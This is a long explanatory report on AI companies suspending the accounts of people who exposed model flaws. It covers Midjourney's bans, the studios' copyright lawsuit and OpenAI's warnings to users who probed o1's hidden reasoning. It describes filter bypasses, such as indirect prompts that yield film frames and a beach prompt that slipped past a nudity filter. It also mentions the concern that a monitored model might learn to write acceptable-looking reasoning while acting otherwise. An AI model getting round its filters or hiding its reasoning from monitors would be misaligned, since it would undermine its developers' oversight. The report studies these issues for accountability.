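# AI companies' bans on researchers and journalists who report model flaws

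## What is a ban on a flaw reporter, and why does it matter?

In late 2023 Reid Southen, a visual artist with credits on several Hollywood films, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills from short prompts. According to *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, by Marcus and Southen, Midjourney closed his account after he reported the first results, and later closed three more that he had opened to continue the work.

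Southen found a model flaw, which is a behaviour of an AI system that its maker forbids or that harms people. The term covers copied pictures and text, unsafe instructions, leaked personal details and abusive images. The people outside the company who find such flaws include academics, journalists, hobbyists and artists with a stake in the findings. A company bans a user by suspending or closing their account. Companies do this for many reasons, including fraud, but this report is about bans on people who had found a flaw or were looking for one. These bans matter because people can test very little on most widely used AI systems without an account.

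### Why testing depends on an account

Most of the best-known AI models are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own servers. Outsiders can't inspect the model itself for flaws, so they have to test it by sending prompts and reading the outputs. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point to two differences from earlier technology. The prominent AI models require an account, while search engines are open to anyone. Social network posts are also often public, while a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. An outsider who wants to know how a chatbot treats, say, a suicidal teenager can't find out by watching other people use it. Someone has to prompt the chatbot, and the developer decides who is allowed to do that.

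Testers can avoid bans by running some models themselves. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, so a tester can run it on a private machine without an account that a company could close. Longpre and colleagues, who do this kind of research themselves, say that much of it focuses on the Llama models for that reason, and on OpenAI's models because they are capable, widely used and easy to query by program. But testers would rather study the systems that millions of people already use, since flaws there do harm now, and companies keep the weights of most of those systems private.

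A banned tester loses access to an account they may also need for work unrelated to the project that caused the trouble. Starting again isn't simple either. Longpre and colleagues mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, and *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a guide to account closures from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, warns that opening a new account to get around a ban may itself break the rules.

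A ban can also erase a user's prompt history. Southen's co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wrote in his newsletter at the time that Midjourney deleted Southen's history on the same day that it revoked his access. Losing the history is an annoyance for an ordinary customer, but a tester needs it as a record of which prompt gave which output and when. A tester who has not saved a copy will struggle to prove a disputed finding. Bans can also cost testers money, because subscriptions are prepaid. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of repeated suspensions without refunds in the hundreds of dollars, which is a lot for a freelance artist, though not for a laboratory.

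The least visible loss is the ability to repeat a test. These systems are partly random, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different tries, and Marcus and Southen say they cannot guarantee other users the results they got. Developers also change their systems while people are testing them. One user posted a prompt that at first made DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, draw a famous film robot, but the system later refused it. A banned tester can't check whether such a repair holds or whether a slightly different prompt still gets through, and has to rely on other people's reports. Other users can continue the work, and in this case Marcus and Southen report that people widely reproduced the general finding within two days. A ban on one person therefore need not keep a flaw hidden, but it does stop the person who knows most about the flaw from following it up.

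Bans also affect people who have not been banned. Some research and reporting never happens because people fear the consequences, which is called a chilling effect. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, or who choose less shocking material, such as text instead of images. This evidence comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, and they admit that the sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone whom the risk had already put off. The omission probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, by an unknown amount.

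### Flaws, vulnerabilities and the rules

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, for instance by getting into another customer's account. Flaws are a broader category. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to the person who asked for it has failed, even though nobody has broken into anything. Researchers often use "vulnerability" for both, although companies have treated the two very differently. In 2024 several researchers who worked on the Longpre paper wrote on the blog of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, that the legal protections most developers then offered outside testers covered only traditional security problems. A tester could therefore be protected when reporting a hole in the login system but not when reporting racist output.

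Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its flaws. The phrase comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to act as an attacker against its own organisation. AI researchers now use it for a wider range of failures and for testing by outsiders, who may have no permission. This broader use causes much of the trouble, because a company that praises red teaming may mean only testing by people it invited.

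A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. People find many flaws without one. Marcus and Southen got recognisable film frames from a one-word prompt that named no film, character or actor, so they had hardly any safeguard to get past. But people also get past strong safeguards. The developer Anthropic published a statement in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models over a reported jailbreak. The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, distinguished universal jailbreaks, which open up a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which yield some information in specific circumstances. Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak in the model Fable 5, but the company suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly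 resistant, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. If that is right, a jailbreak doesn't prove that the developer was careless, and outsiders will have flaws to report for as long as people use these systems.

The terms of service are the contract a user accepts to get an account, and the usage policy lists the uses the company forbids. The terms require users to follow the policy, so the company may close the account of anyone who breaks it or take them to court. Usage policies generally forbid prompts that draw out certain kinds of output, including some that are legal. This conflicts with the work of red teamers, who test models by trying to draw out forbidden output. Longpre and colleagues found in March 2024 that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and the chatbot maker Inflection all prohibited much of the research that had exposed jailbreaks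 and similar flaws. The researchers accept that companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, and think the effect on testers was inadvertent.

### Why a prompt does not show who sent it

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to make a poison. One is testing whether it will refuse and will tell the company if it doesn't, while the other wants to poison someone. The company receives the same words from both. It can't tell them apart by their repeated attempts either, because a careful tester and someone who wants the instructions will both try many phrasings.

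The usual definition of good-faith research is of little help to a company when a prompt arrives. Under a 2022 US Department of Justice policy, which Longpre and colleagues quote and extend from security to AI safety, researchers act in good faith if they test solely to find or fix a weakness, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make things safer. These conditions all concern the person's purpose and later conduct, which a company might learn from an application form, an appeal or a published paper, but not from the text of the prompt. The researchers writing on the Knight First Amendment Institute's blog concede that telling legitimate research from malicious use is the hard part of any promise not to ban testers, though they think independent reviewers could make it manageable.

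Automated filters also make mistakes. Marcus and Southen mention a friend who asked Microsoft's Bing for a picture of a toilet in a sun-baked desert, and Bing blocked the request with a warning about unsafe content. A misuse classifier, an automated system that flags conversations or accounts as likely abuse, can make the same sort of mistake, called a false positive, about a whole account.

Companies should still block some prompts, because some output, especially some images, is illegal to produce in certain countries whatever the reason for asking. But Longpre and colleagues argue that strict rules of this kind discourage well-meaning people from studying the weaknesses that malicious people exploit. Their argument makes sense because losing an account can hurt a researcher, who may no longer be able to study the subject of their career, more than a scammer, who loses a tool.

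### Four situations that look alike

News reports and social media posts about "banned researchers" tend to run together events that have little in common.

Bans draw the most anger when they follow the publication of a flaw in the company's own model. Southen's first ban was of this kind. A Midjourney user named Boucher described another, telling the Daily Dot that the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article appeared about a flaw he had found. He said he had stumbled on it while asking for pictures of a "dystopian resort". His case rests on his word. People readily allege retaliation in such cases because the company has an obvious interest in silence, but neither that interest nor the timing of a ban proves that the company retaliated.

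Sometimes testing a model triggers a ban or a warning before the researcher has published anything. Longpre and colleagues say they know of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had typed. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, though many researchers were cautious about testing its models. The complaint in these cases is about broad rules and crude detection, not retaliation for publishing. But the two kinds of ban can overlap. By the time Midjourney closed Southen's later accounts, he was both publishing results and producing more of them, and either could have set off the ban.

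Some cases involve a researcher who has exposed another company's product. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j said that OpenAI had closed his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse", Kiến Thức reported. He had been posting about how he took administrator control of a 2025 Samsung television to learn what data it collected. He denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the flag. If his version is accurate, OpenAI had nothing of its own to hide, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI silences its critics, though it may show something about how the company polices security work.

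AI companies also ban accounts for plain misuse. The News International's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* summarises an OpenAI report on accounts it had closed. One group ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Others posed as law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that it said had hidden their location and promoted a think tank tied to an influence operation, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Few people would want OpenAI to leave such accounts open. These bans are relevant because a company that bans a tester is using a power it also needs against swindlers.

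A ban on a journalist may fit none of these. The partisan site RedState's *So It Begins* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI closed the account of Real America's Voice, a conservative American broadcaster, for alleged "election interference", then restored it, called the closure a mistake and apologised. The broadcaster said its staff had used ChatGPT for scripts, graphics and coding. Nobody there claimed to have found a flaw in the model, so the episode is evidence of an enforcement error but doesn't show how OpenAI treats people who report flaws.

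### The precedent from social media

Researchers had a similar dispute with Facebook, now Meta, before most people had heard of chatbots. In September 2020, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University launched the Ad Observatory, a website that let reporters and the public study political advertising on Facebook. American broadcasters have to disclose information about the political ads they carry, but Facebook, which nearly 70% of Americans used, faced no such federal requirement (NYU Tandon, 2020).

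The data came from Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the advertisements they saw and how each advertiser had targeted them. It had 16,000 volunteers by the time of *Testimony of Laura Edelson* (Edelson, 2021), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Their data showed that Facebook's public archive was missing more than 100,000 political advertisements. The project checked Facebook's account of its advertising system against what users actually saw, which is roughly how a red teamer checks a company's account of its model.

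Facebook wrote to the researchers in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, demanding that they stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Clark (2021) justified the company's decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, writing that the extension collected data by unauthorised means, evaded Facebook's detection systems and gathered information about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers for a year and offered them another data set, which they declined. Clark also linked the action to a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had imposed on the company.

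The researchers disputed nearly all of this. Edelson testified that Facebook was invoking the privacy of advertisers, whose ads are public anyway, and that security engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had examined the extension and found no privacy problem. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, the researchers' lawyers pointed out that the accounts were disabled hours after Edelson had told Facebook that the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. But the warning from the previous October shows that the dispute was much older than the new study.

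Two days after the ban, Levine (2021), the acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Facebook's chief executive in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the decree did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He noted that the company had already acknowledged this, and hoped that it was not using privacy as a "pretext". This refuted the claim that Facebook had no choice, but left open whether it sincerely objected to the data collection. Levine said that settling such disputes was not the agency's role. The accounts were still closed when Edelson testified in late September.

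The ban cut off the two researchers' access to the programming interface of Facebook's advertisement archive and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread. By Edelson's count, it also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project. Ad Observer kept running because its data came from volunteers' browsers, not the researchers' accounts. If the maker of a closed model bans a tester, the tester has no similar source of data unless other customers are willing to type the prompts and risk their own accounts.

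## What happened to people who published Midjourney's failures?

Midjourney sells subscriptions to its image generator. In early 2024 they cost between $10 and $120 a month, according to Thalen's *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*, and customers could type prompts into the company's server on the chat service Discord. Between March 2023 and February 2024, at least four people said they had lost their accounts soon after pictures they had made with Midjourney drew public attention. All but the first, Eliot Higgins, had wanted to show that something was wrong with the product.

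### Fake photographs of politicians

Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group of journalists who investigate events using publicly available material. On Monday 20 March 2023, when New York prosecutors seemed about to indict Donald Trump, he began posting fake pictures of Trump's arrest on Twitter, made with version 5 of Midjourney. The series grew to 50 images, which also showed his family's reaction, Trump in jail and his escape. The Decoder reported that more than five million people saw the series, and BuzzFeed News reported that some Twitter users thought the pictures were real.

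By Wednesday, Higgins was saying that Midjourney appeared to have banned him. He could no longer get into its Discord server, and the company had not told him which rule he had broken, International Business Times reported. The Washington Examiner (2023) wrote that the ban came within 24 hours, but his first pictures had been public for about two days by then. Midjourney did not answer the Examiner's questions and had not replied to BuzzFeed News by the time its story was published, so our information about the ban comes from Higgins. Midjourney also stopped accepting the word "arrested" in prompts, which is clearer evidence of how it reacted to the pictures.

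Higgins did not contest the ban. He told BuzzFeed News that he had been testing how complex a prompt could get, that the results amused him, and that he "didn't intend to do any clever criticism". He suspected he had been pushing his luck. His case differs from those of people who reported a defect, because the model had done what he asked and he had no complaint about it. The danger came from the pictures he spread, which showed a real person in an event that had not happened. He accidentally showed Midjourney a kind of output it wanted to prevent.

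In 2022 Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, remarked that almost no one noticed the list of blocked words unless they were trying to "create drama", which he said the terms of service forbade. The remark appears in a Verge article that TechYes reproduces. Read literally, a rule against drama would let the company act against almost any criticism that attracts attention.

The artist Justin Brown, unlike Higgins, meant his pictures as a warning. In mid-2023 he posted fake photographs on Reddit of politicians cheating on their wives, in a series about how AI would change blackmail. Midjourney banned him almost at once. In PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023), he said the company had given him no direct reason and had previously refused some of his prompts without banning him. He had made the pictures months earlier, so the publicity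 probably brought them to Midjourney's attention.

Brown would rather have kept the account, but thought a ban might at least mean some accountability for people who make harmful pictures. He also pointed out that banning someone months after they make a picture is too late to stop the harm. Thalen, who mentioned the case the following year, was not surprised by the ban because the pictures broke Midjourney's policies.

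### Southen's first ban

Southen's pictures raised the question of whether the model was copying films. Midjourney released the V6 alpha, an early test version of its sixth model, on 21 December 2023. Southen described what followed in an interview with Plunkett (*Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*). Someone sent him a picture that another user had made by asking for the title character of the 2019 film *Joker*. He laid it over a frame from the film and found them almost identical. He then set up his own account and began posting the pictures he made with it.

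Midjourney banned him within 12 hours, he said. He counted three bans, all without explanation or refund. Months later, by his account, Holz offered him $100 to read books about an AI utopia. One passage in Marcus and Southen's article can be read as describing four bans, but their summary also gives three.

Most of these details come from Southen alone, although others wrote about the first ban. Marcus described it in his newsletter the next day and called it retaliation. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) reported it a week later. Neither piece includes an explanation from the company.

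Southen's main argument for retaliation was that other users had posted similar pictures and kept their accounts. Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement* quotes him as saying that "they chose to ban me specifically because I was critical of them". DailyAI's coverage gives this a little support, because it described a near copy of a *Star Wars* scene that another user, Katie Conrad, had posted, but mentioned a ban only for Southen. The comparison would be stronger if anyone knew how many pictures each of them had made, or whether Midjourney had seen both sets of posts.

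Southen was also an interested party. He works as a concept artist for films, and he told Plunkett that his income had fallen by more than half in two years. He hoped the studios, especially Disney, would notice what he had found, and called this "the ultimate goal". Midjourney was therefore dealing with someone who wanted the owners of the films to act against it, although his interest doesn't make the pictures less accurate.

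### The new clause on intellectual property

Midjourney changed its terms of service within 48 hours of Southen's reports, according to his posts. Marcus and Southen date the change to just before Christmas. The new wording forbids users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", and names copyrights, patents and trademarks as examples. Anyone who does so risks legal action or a permanent ban.

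Midjourney's terms probably mentioned infringement before December. The day after the first ban, Marcus quoted a passage about it from the terms and joked that it was good to know the company had heard of the concept. He did not say which version he was quoting, but if it was the older one, the company had already warned users about infringement. In December it added a rule against attempts to infringe and an explicit threat of a permanent ban.

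Southen told Plunkett that Midjourney banned him and then updated its terms overnight without telling its users. If so, Midjourney can't have based the first ban on the new clause, though it could have relied on an older rule. The new wording applied to any account he opened after the change.

Someone who types a prompt to find out whether the model will copy a film does, in a sense, "try" to get an infringing picture, even if they only mean to document it. Read this way, the clause is harsher on testers than on customers who receive a copy by accident. Marcus and Southen made a similar complaint, writing that the change might discourage or even rule out red teaming.

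A tester could argue that showing a copied picture to criticise the copying violates nobody's rights. The American copyright doctrine of fair use allows some uses of a work without permission, and Marcus and Southen list criticism and scientific evaluation among its purposes. The argument might well succeed in court, but it is less useful to someone whose account is already gone, because the company applies the clause before any court rules.

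DailyAI also read the new terms as making the user responsible for copying, and asked whether an artist whose work someone had photocopied would complain to Xerox. Marcus and Southen compared image generators with a simple drawing program, in which everything belongs to the user unless the user brings in other people's material. The drawing program is the better comparison for many of their results, because a Midjourney user, unlike someone at a photocopier, may never have seen the film that the model reproduces.

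### What the Marcus and Southen study found

Marcus contacted Southen almost as soon as the first posts appeared, and they worked together through the rest of December. Their article came out in January 2024 as a guest post in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Southen devised the investigation and produced all the images, and Marcus wrote the first draft.

They tested Midjourney in three steps and gave the model less help each time:

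- They began with short prompts that named a film, and got pictures nearly identical to shots from it.
- They then described characters without naming them or the works they came from. The model still drew recognisable figures from films and video games, including Darth Vader.
- Finally they tried to get whole film frames without asking for any film directly, and ended with the one-word prompt.

Over two weeks they found hundreds of examples of recognisable characters. They then tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing and got similar results. A two-word request for animated toys, for example, produced a range of well-known characters. They mention no ban from OpenAI or Microsoft.

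The second and third steps matter most to the argument. If a user asks for Darth Vader and gets him, the company can say that the user wanted a copy, but that reply doesn't work when the prompt names nobody. The user could then publish the picture without knowing that it belongs to someone else, and Marcus and Southen found no warning about this outside the terms of service.

They are careful to call near-verbatim outputs like these "existence proofs", a term from mathematics. One example shows that something can happen, but not how often. They published chosen examples without a full record of their prompts, so a reader can't tell whether the hundreds of hits came from a thousand attempts or fifty thousand. To measure a rate, they would have to fix a list of prompts in advance, run each one many times and count every result. That is hard to do when the company keeps closing the tester's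 accounts, and Southen also expected the test version to disappear after the holidays. He told Plunkett that he was short of sleep and that most of the breakthroughs came at about three in the morning.

He also told Plunkett that prompts for *Dune* and the video game *The Last of Us Part II* returned almost the same picture every time. That is stronger evidence of memorisation than a single match, but he gave no count.

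The choice of films also limits the study. A reader commenting under the article objected that the model reproduces famous images because so many copies of them circulate, and that it could not memorize a little-known photographer's only copy of a picture. Marcus and Southen did mostly look for famous works, so their results provide little evidence about obscure ones, but the objection does not weaken their claim about the films.

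The pictures are also indirect evidence of what the model was trained on. Marcus and Southen thought it "all but certain" that version 6 had learned from copyrighted material, because it is hard to see how else a model could reproduce a particular frame. They could not tell whether Midjourney had a licence for any of it, but suspected it lacked one for at least some.

Other people soon got similar results. Marcus noted that Avram Piltch of the technology site Tom's Hardware had reproduced the gist of the study. According to a news summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the New York Times also reported on near copies from Midjourney later in January. So the basic finding doesn't depend on Southen's word, though much of the account of his bans does.

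### Boucher and the nudity filter

Tim Boucher, a former content moderator who lives in Canada, has written and illustrated more than a hundred short books with AI tools. In January 2024 he was using Midjourney's version 6 alpha to make pictures of a beach resort for his next book when it generated a nude figure he had not asked for. Midjourney forbade nudity in its guidelines, but acknowledged there that innocent prompts would sometimes produce it and asked users to "self-police" by deleting such pictures at once.

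On 15 January, Boucher published a blog post and a separate collection of 104 nude and nearly nude images. In *Nudes & Near Nudes in Midjourney v6 Alpha*, Boucher (2024) wrote that he had found the weakness in Midjourney's filter innocently and then exploited it on purpose. The software cancelled many of his attempts as unsafe, though he understood that these cancellations did not count against his account. He was wary of a ban, and he also hesitated to publish because he did not want the company to repair the filter.

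The Debrief, a news site, later called Boucher a "whistleblower", which doesn't quite fit the post. The flaw was real whatever his reasons for pursuing it, but in January he was hoping that nobody would fix it, which is hard to call good-faith research. He argued for safety more strongly after the ban than before it.

For two weeks Midjourney did nothing to Boucher's account. He then worked with The Debrief on an article. On 31 January The Debrief ran its own tests with his support and easily got nude images from a prompt that mentioned only a beach party. The article appeared on 1 February. Less than 24 hours later, on 2 February, Boucher found that Midjourney had blocked him, with a message that referred him to its moderation guidelines. He reproduces the message in *Midjourney Banning AI Researchers* and says it named no rule.

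Boucher concluded that Midjourney had presumably banned him because of the article. The timing supports him, since his own post had been public for two weeks without a ban before the press coverage. But he also wrote that he had taken out another month's subscription only to help with The Debrief's article, and the tests on 31 January had just produced more forbidden pictures. The Debrief did not state whose account it had used. Midjourney's staff may also have learned of the 104 images from the article and applied their rule against nudity. In that case the article did lead to the ban, though not necessarily because it was critical.

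Boucher explained why he hadn't told Midjourney first. The only email address he could find was for billing, and when he had written to it about bugs and privacy, a stock reply sent him to the Discord server. The server had about 17 million members, so a report there would have been public anyway. He expected the staff to ignore him and other users to attack him, so he published on his blog, which he said hardly anyone read.

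The ban also cut him off from his earlier pictures, including those that broke no rule, although Midjourney's terms gave users ownership of what they made. He asked for a refund and access to the images. He also cited Canadian privacy law to request the company's data about him and the reason for the ban. He had received no reply when The Debrief published *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*. The Debrief also got no comment from Midjourney.

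After the ban, the Daily Dot set up its own account and tried several prompts about beach parties to check whether the flaw was still there. Thalen reported that the prompts did not set off the filters and produced several realistic nude images. He asked Midjourney whether it had addressed the problem and got no reply before publication. This test is the best evidence in Boucher's case because the Daily Dot had no part in the original tests. As with Marcus and Southen, however, neither outlet reported how many attempts it made, so the results show that the filter failed but not how often.

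Boucher wrote that he would have accepted the ban if Midjourney had then fixed its nudity filter. The company had acted faster in the earlier cases, when it blocked a word after Higgins's pictures spread and rewrote its terms after Southen's. The filter was still failing about a week after Boucher lost his account, at least for the prompts the Daily Dot tried. But a week is a short time to repair a filter, and the coverage stopped soon afterwards.

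### The studios' lawsuit

Southen got the attention he wanted from the film industry about eighteen months after his first posts. On 11 June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes it as the first case major Hollywood studios had brought against a generative AI company. Warner Bros. later made similar claims, and the court combined the cases.

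Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls the image generator a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. The studios claim that Midjourney directly infringed their copyrights by copying and distributing their works, and that it is secondarily liable for infringement by its users.

The studios' evidence looks much like Southen's. Willison noted in *Disney and Universal Sue AI Company Midjourney for Copyright Infringement* that most of the complaint's 110 pages are examples of supposedly infringing images. The studios show short prompts alongside the resulting images. One prompt asks for Chewbacca in a screenshot from a film, and another for an animated picture of Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), this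 emphasis on outputs was unusual because earlier lawsuits against AI developers had mostly concerned training material.

The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Plunkett recognised many of the comparisons from 2023. He wrote that the Marcus and Southen report comes up several times in letters between Disney and Midjourney, and that their pictures feature prominently. Southen is not a party to the case, and the studios are suing over copyright. If they win, the court will have confirmed much of what he reported without deciding whether Midjourney was entitled to ban him.

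The studios also have a defense that he and other outside testers lack. The December 2023 clause forbids users to try to violate the rights of others, and a studio that prompts for its own characters violates no one else's rights.

Before suing, Disney and Universal each wrote to Midjourney and asked it to stop. According to the complaint, as eWeek reported, Midjourney told Disney that it was reviewing the letter and never answered Universal. The studios say that Midjourney could easily have prevented the copying by refusing prompts for their characters and screening the finished pictures, since it already filters nudity and violence. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, they also cite Midjourney's terms of service, which reserve the right to remove repeat infringers and block some prompts automatically, as proof of control.

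Marcus and Southen were less confident that filters would work. They thought blocking a famous name would be trivial, but expected that there would always be indirect prompts no one had foreseen. Boucher's experience supports their doubts, because the nudity filter that the studios cite as a model failed on a request for beach pictures. A filter could still stop the most direct requests, such as the prompts for Chewbacca and Sulley.

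Midjourney answered the suit in August 2025 by arguing that training an AI model is fair use, according to The Express Tribune's *Midjourney responds to Disney and Universal lawsuit, cites fair use* (2025). It also wanted the studios to reveal how they use AI. In June 2026 the court allowed only limited questions on that subject, such as those about harm to the studios' market, and refused most of the broader requests, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*. Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling on 29 June, The Art Newspaper (2026) reported.

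In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on the claim about its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). In that case, record labels had tried to hold the internet provider Cox responsible for customers who pirated music. The court ruled that a company must intend the infringement to be liable, and that merely offering a service to the public knowing some people will use it to infringe isn't enough. Intent can be proved by showing either that the company actively encouraged infringement or that it offered a service with no substantial lawful use (Baker Botts, *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut*, 2026).

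Under the decision, proof that Midjourney knew about the copying, whether from Southen's posts or the studios' own letters, helps the studios less. They need evidence that Midjourney encouraged the copying. In August they told the court that Midjourney was misreading the decision and that it still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

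In the studios' lawsuit against Midjourney, a magistrate judge approved an agreement on 29 September 2026 that requires the company to copy its training data into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. The company must hand over all the images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with the data for its video model, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that it has left nothing out (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). This includes the data for version 6, which Marcus and Southen had to study through its pictures to infer that it had trained on films. The studios' experts will be able to search the data for the film frames themselves.

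At a hearing on 23 November 2026, the trial judge said he was inclined to let the studios pursue their theory that Midjourney encouraged users to infringe. Clough (2026) reported in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* that the judge doubted he could settle a dispute about the company's public image gallery from the written claims alone. The judge has not yet ruled, but the studios' claim that Midjourney itself copied their films will go ahead either way, because the company's motion concerns only its responsibility for what users do.

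## What have OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers done?

Midjourney's bans are the best documented because the people who lost their accounts gave their names and posted about it. There is less evidence about other developers, and for the early years it comes mostly from one sentence published in March 2024. In it, Longpre and 22 co-authors listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection alongside Midjourney as companies that had suspended researchers' accounts. The only case they described was Southen's.

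The sentence deserves some trust. Most of the authors worked at universities, including MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and several had published attacks on language models, so they were likely to hear when a colleague lost an account. They also criticised companies whose products they needed for their work. They were selective, leaving Google and Meta off the list although they examined both companies' policies in the same paper.

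But the authors were also arguing that developers should protect testers, and suspensions support that argument. Southen is one of the authors, so the paper can't independently confirm his story. His involvement may also explain why they knew of more suspensions at Midjourney than at any other company. The three bans he counted would be enough to put Midjourney first if the other companies had each suspended only one or two testers.

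The sentence also doesn't give a motive, and the suspended testers may not have known it either. The paper compared seven developers and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Anthropic did neither, so a tester it suspended at that time may never have learned why. There is therefore fair evidence that four companies suspended people doing research, but not that the research was the reason. Meta's absence from the list means little, since a tester who runs Llama on a private machine has no account for Meta to suspend.

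### Warnings about o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Users could not read its full reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison found it frustrating that customers using the programming interface paid for this hidden text without seeing it. Some people tried to get the model to reveal the text, and OpenAI sent them warnings.

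OpenAI accused users who probed its o1 model of trying to circumvent its safeguards, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users Who Probe ChatGPT o1* (2024), which summarises a report by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes an email in which OpenAI told a user to stop and warned that further violations could lead to losing access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", apparently a label for the new models. The headlines about bans slightly overstated this threat, since a user who lost the reasoning models could presumably still have used the rest of ChatGPT.

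Two users' reports suggest that the detection was crude. One, who posts on X as thebes, said that including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt was enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, told the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace and still got a policy warning. PC Gamer took his result as fairly concrete evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context. Two people's posts can't establish that, but Goodside's request doesn't seem to have been an attempt to extract anything, and a filter that reacted to the phrase would explain both reports.

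OpenAI had published its reasons for hiding the text, and Willison quotes them. The company hoped to "read the mind" of the model, for instance by checking its reasoning for signs that it was manipulating the user. The check only works if the model reasons freely. If OpenAI trained the reasoning to follow its content policies, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still doing something unacceptable. But reasoning that hasn't been trained this way may contain material the company doesn't want customers to read, so OpenAI hid it. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". It presumably feared that rivals would train their own models on the reasoning.

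The monitoring argument is serious, but it better explains why OpenAI hid the reasoning than why it threatened people who looked for it. One user who extracts a fragment does not change how OpenAI trained the model. If thousands did, the company would face pressure to clean up the reasoning and would lose the check it wanted. The commercial reason applies to every user, honest or not. A tester who suspected that o1 was manipulating people would want to compare its reasoning with its answers, which is the check OpenAI proposed to keep for itself.

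People received these warnings for what they typed rather than for anything they had published, and most of them were probably just curious. Still, a model that reveals reasoning its maker has told it to hide has a flaw in the sense used here, and anyone who tried to find that flaw risked losing access to the model.

### The Samsung television

Log4j, the security researcher whose account OpenAI closed in October 2026, began examining his Samsung television because it showed him "weirdly targeted ads". He first tried the firmware, the television's built-in software, but Samsung had encrypted it. He then opened the television, connected to its circuit board and took full control of the system, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* (2026). He posted his findings on X as he worked.

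He said the $3,000 set had an always-on voice service, a system that recognised whatever was on the screen, location tracking and software that mapped the home network. He said the set sent data to Samsung and about 400 partners. Cybernews' *Samsung accused of spying on users and then sharing data* adds that he found counters for barking dogs and crying babies, and a feature that gave Samsung's support staff remote access to the set. He also said that a television without a microphone would look for one in a connected device, such as a soundbar.

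When CafeF wrote about these findings, nobody had independently confirmed them and Samsung had not commented publicly. In 2015 the company had said that its smart televisions did not monitor living-room conversations. An engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tested part of the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports that the engineer saw a television open its microphone for five seconds and then stop, with no further activity hours later. The engineer had already modified that set and switched off several of its functions, so an ordinary one might behave differently. Finding code for a feature also doesn't prove that the feature runs or that the recordings leave the house.

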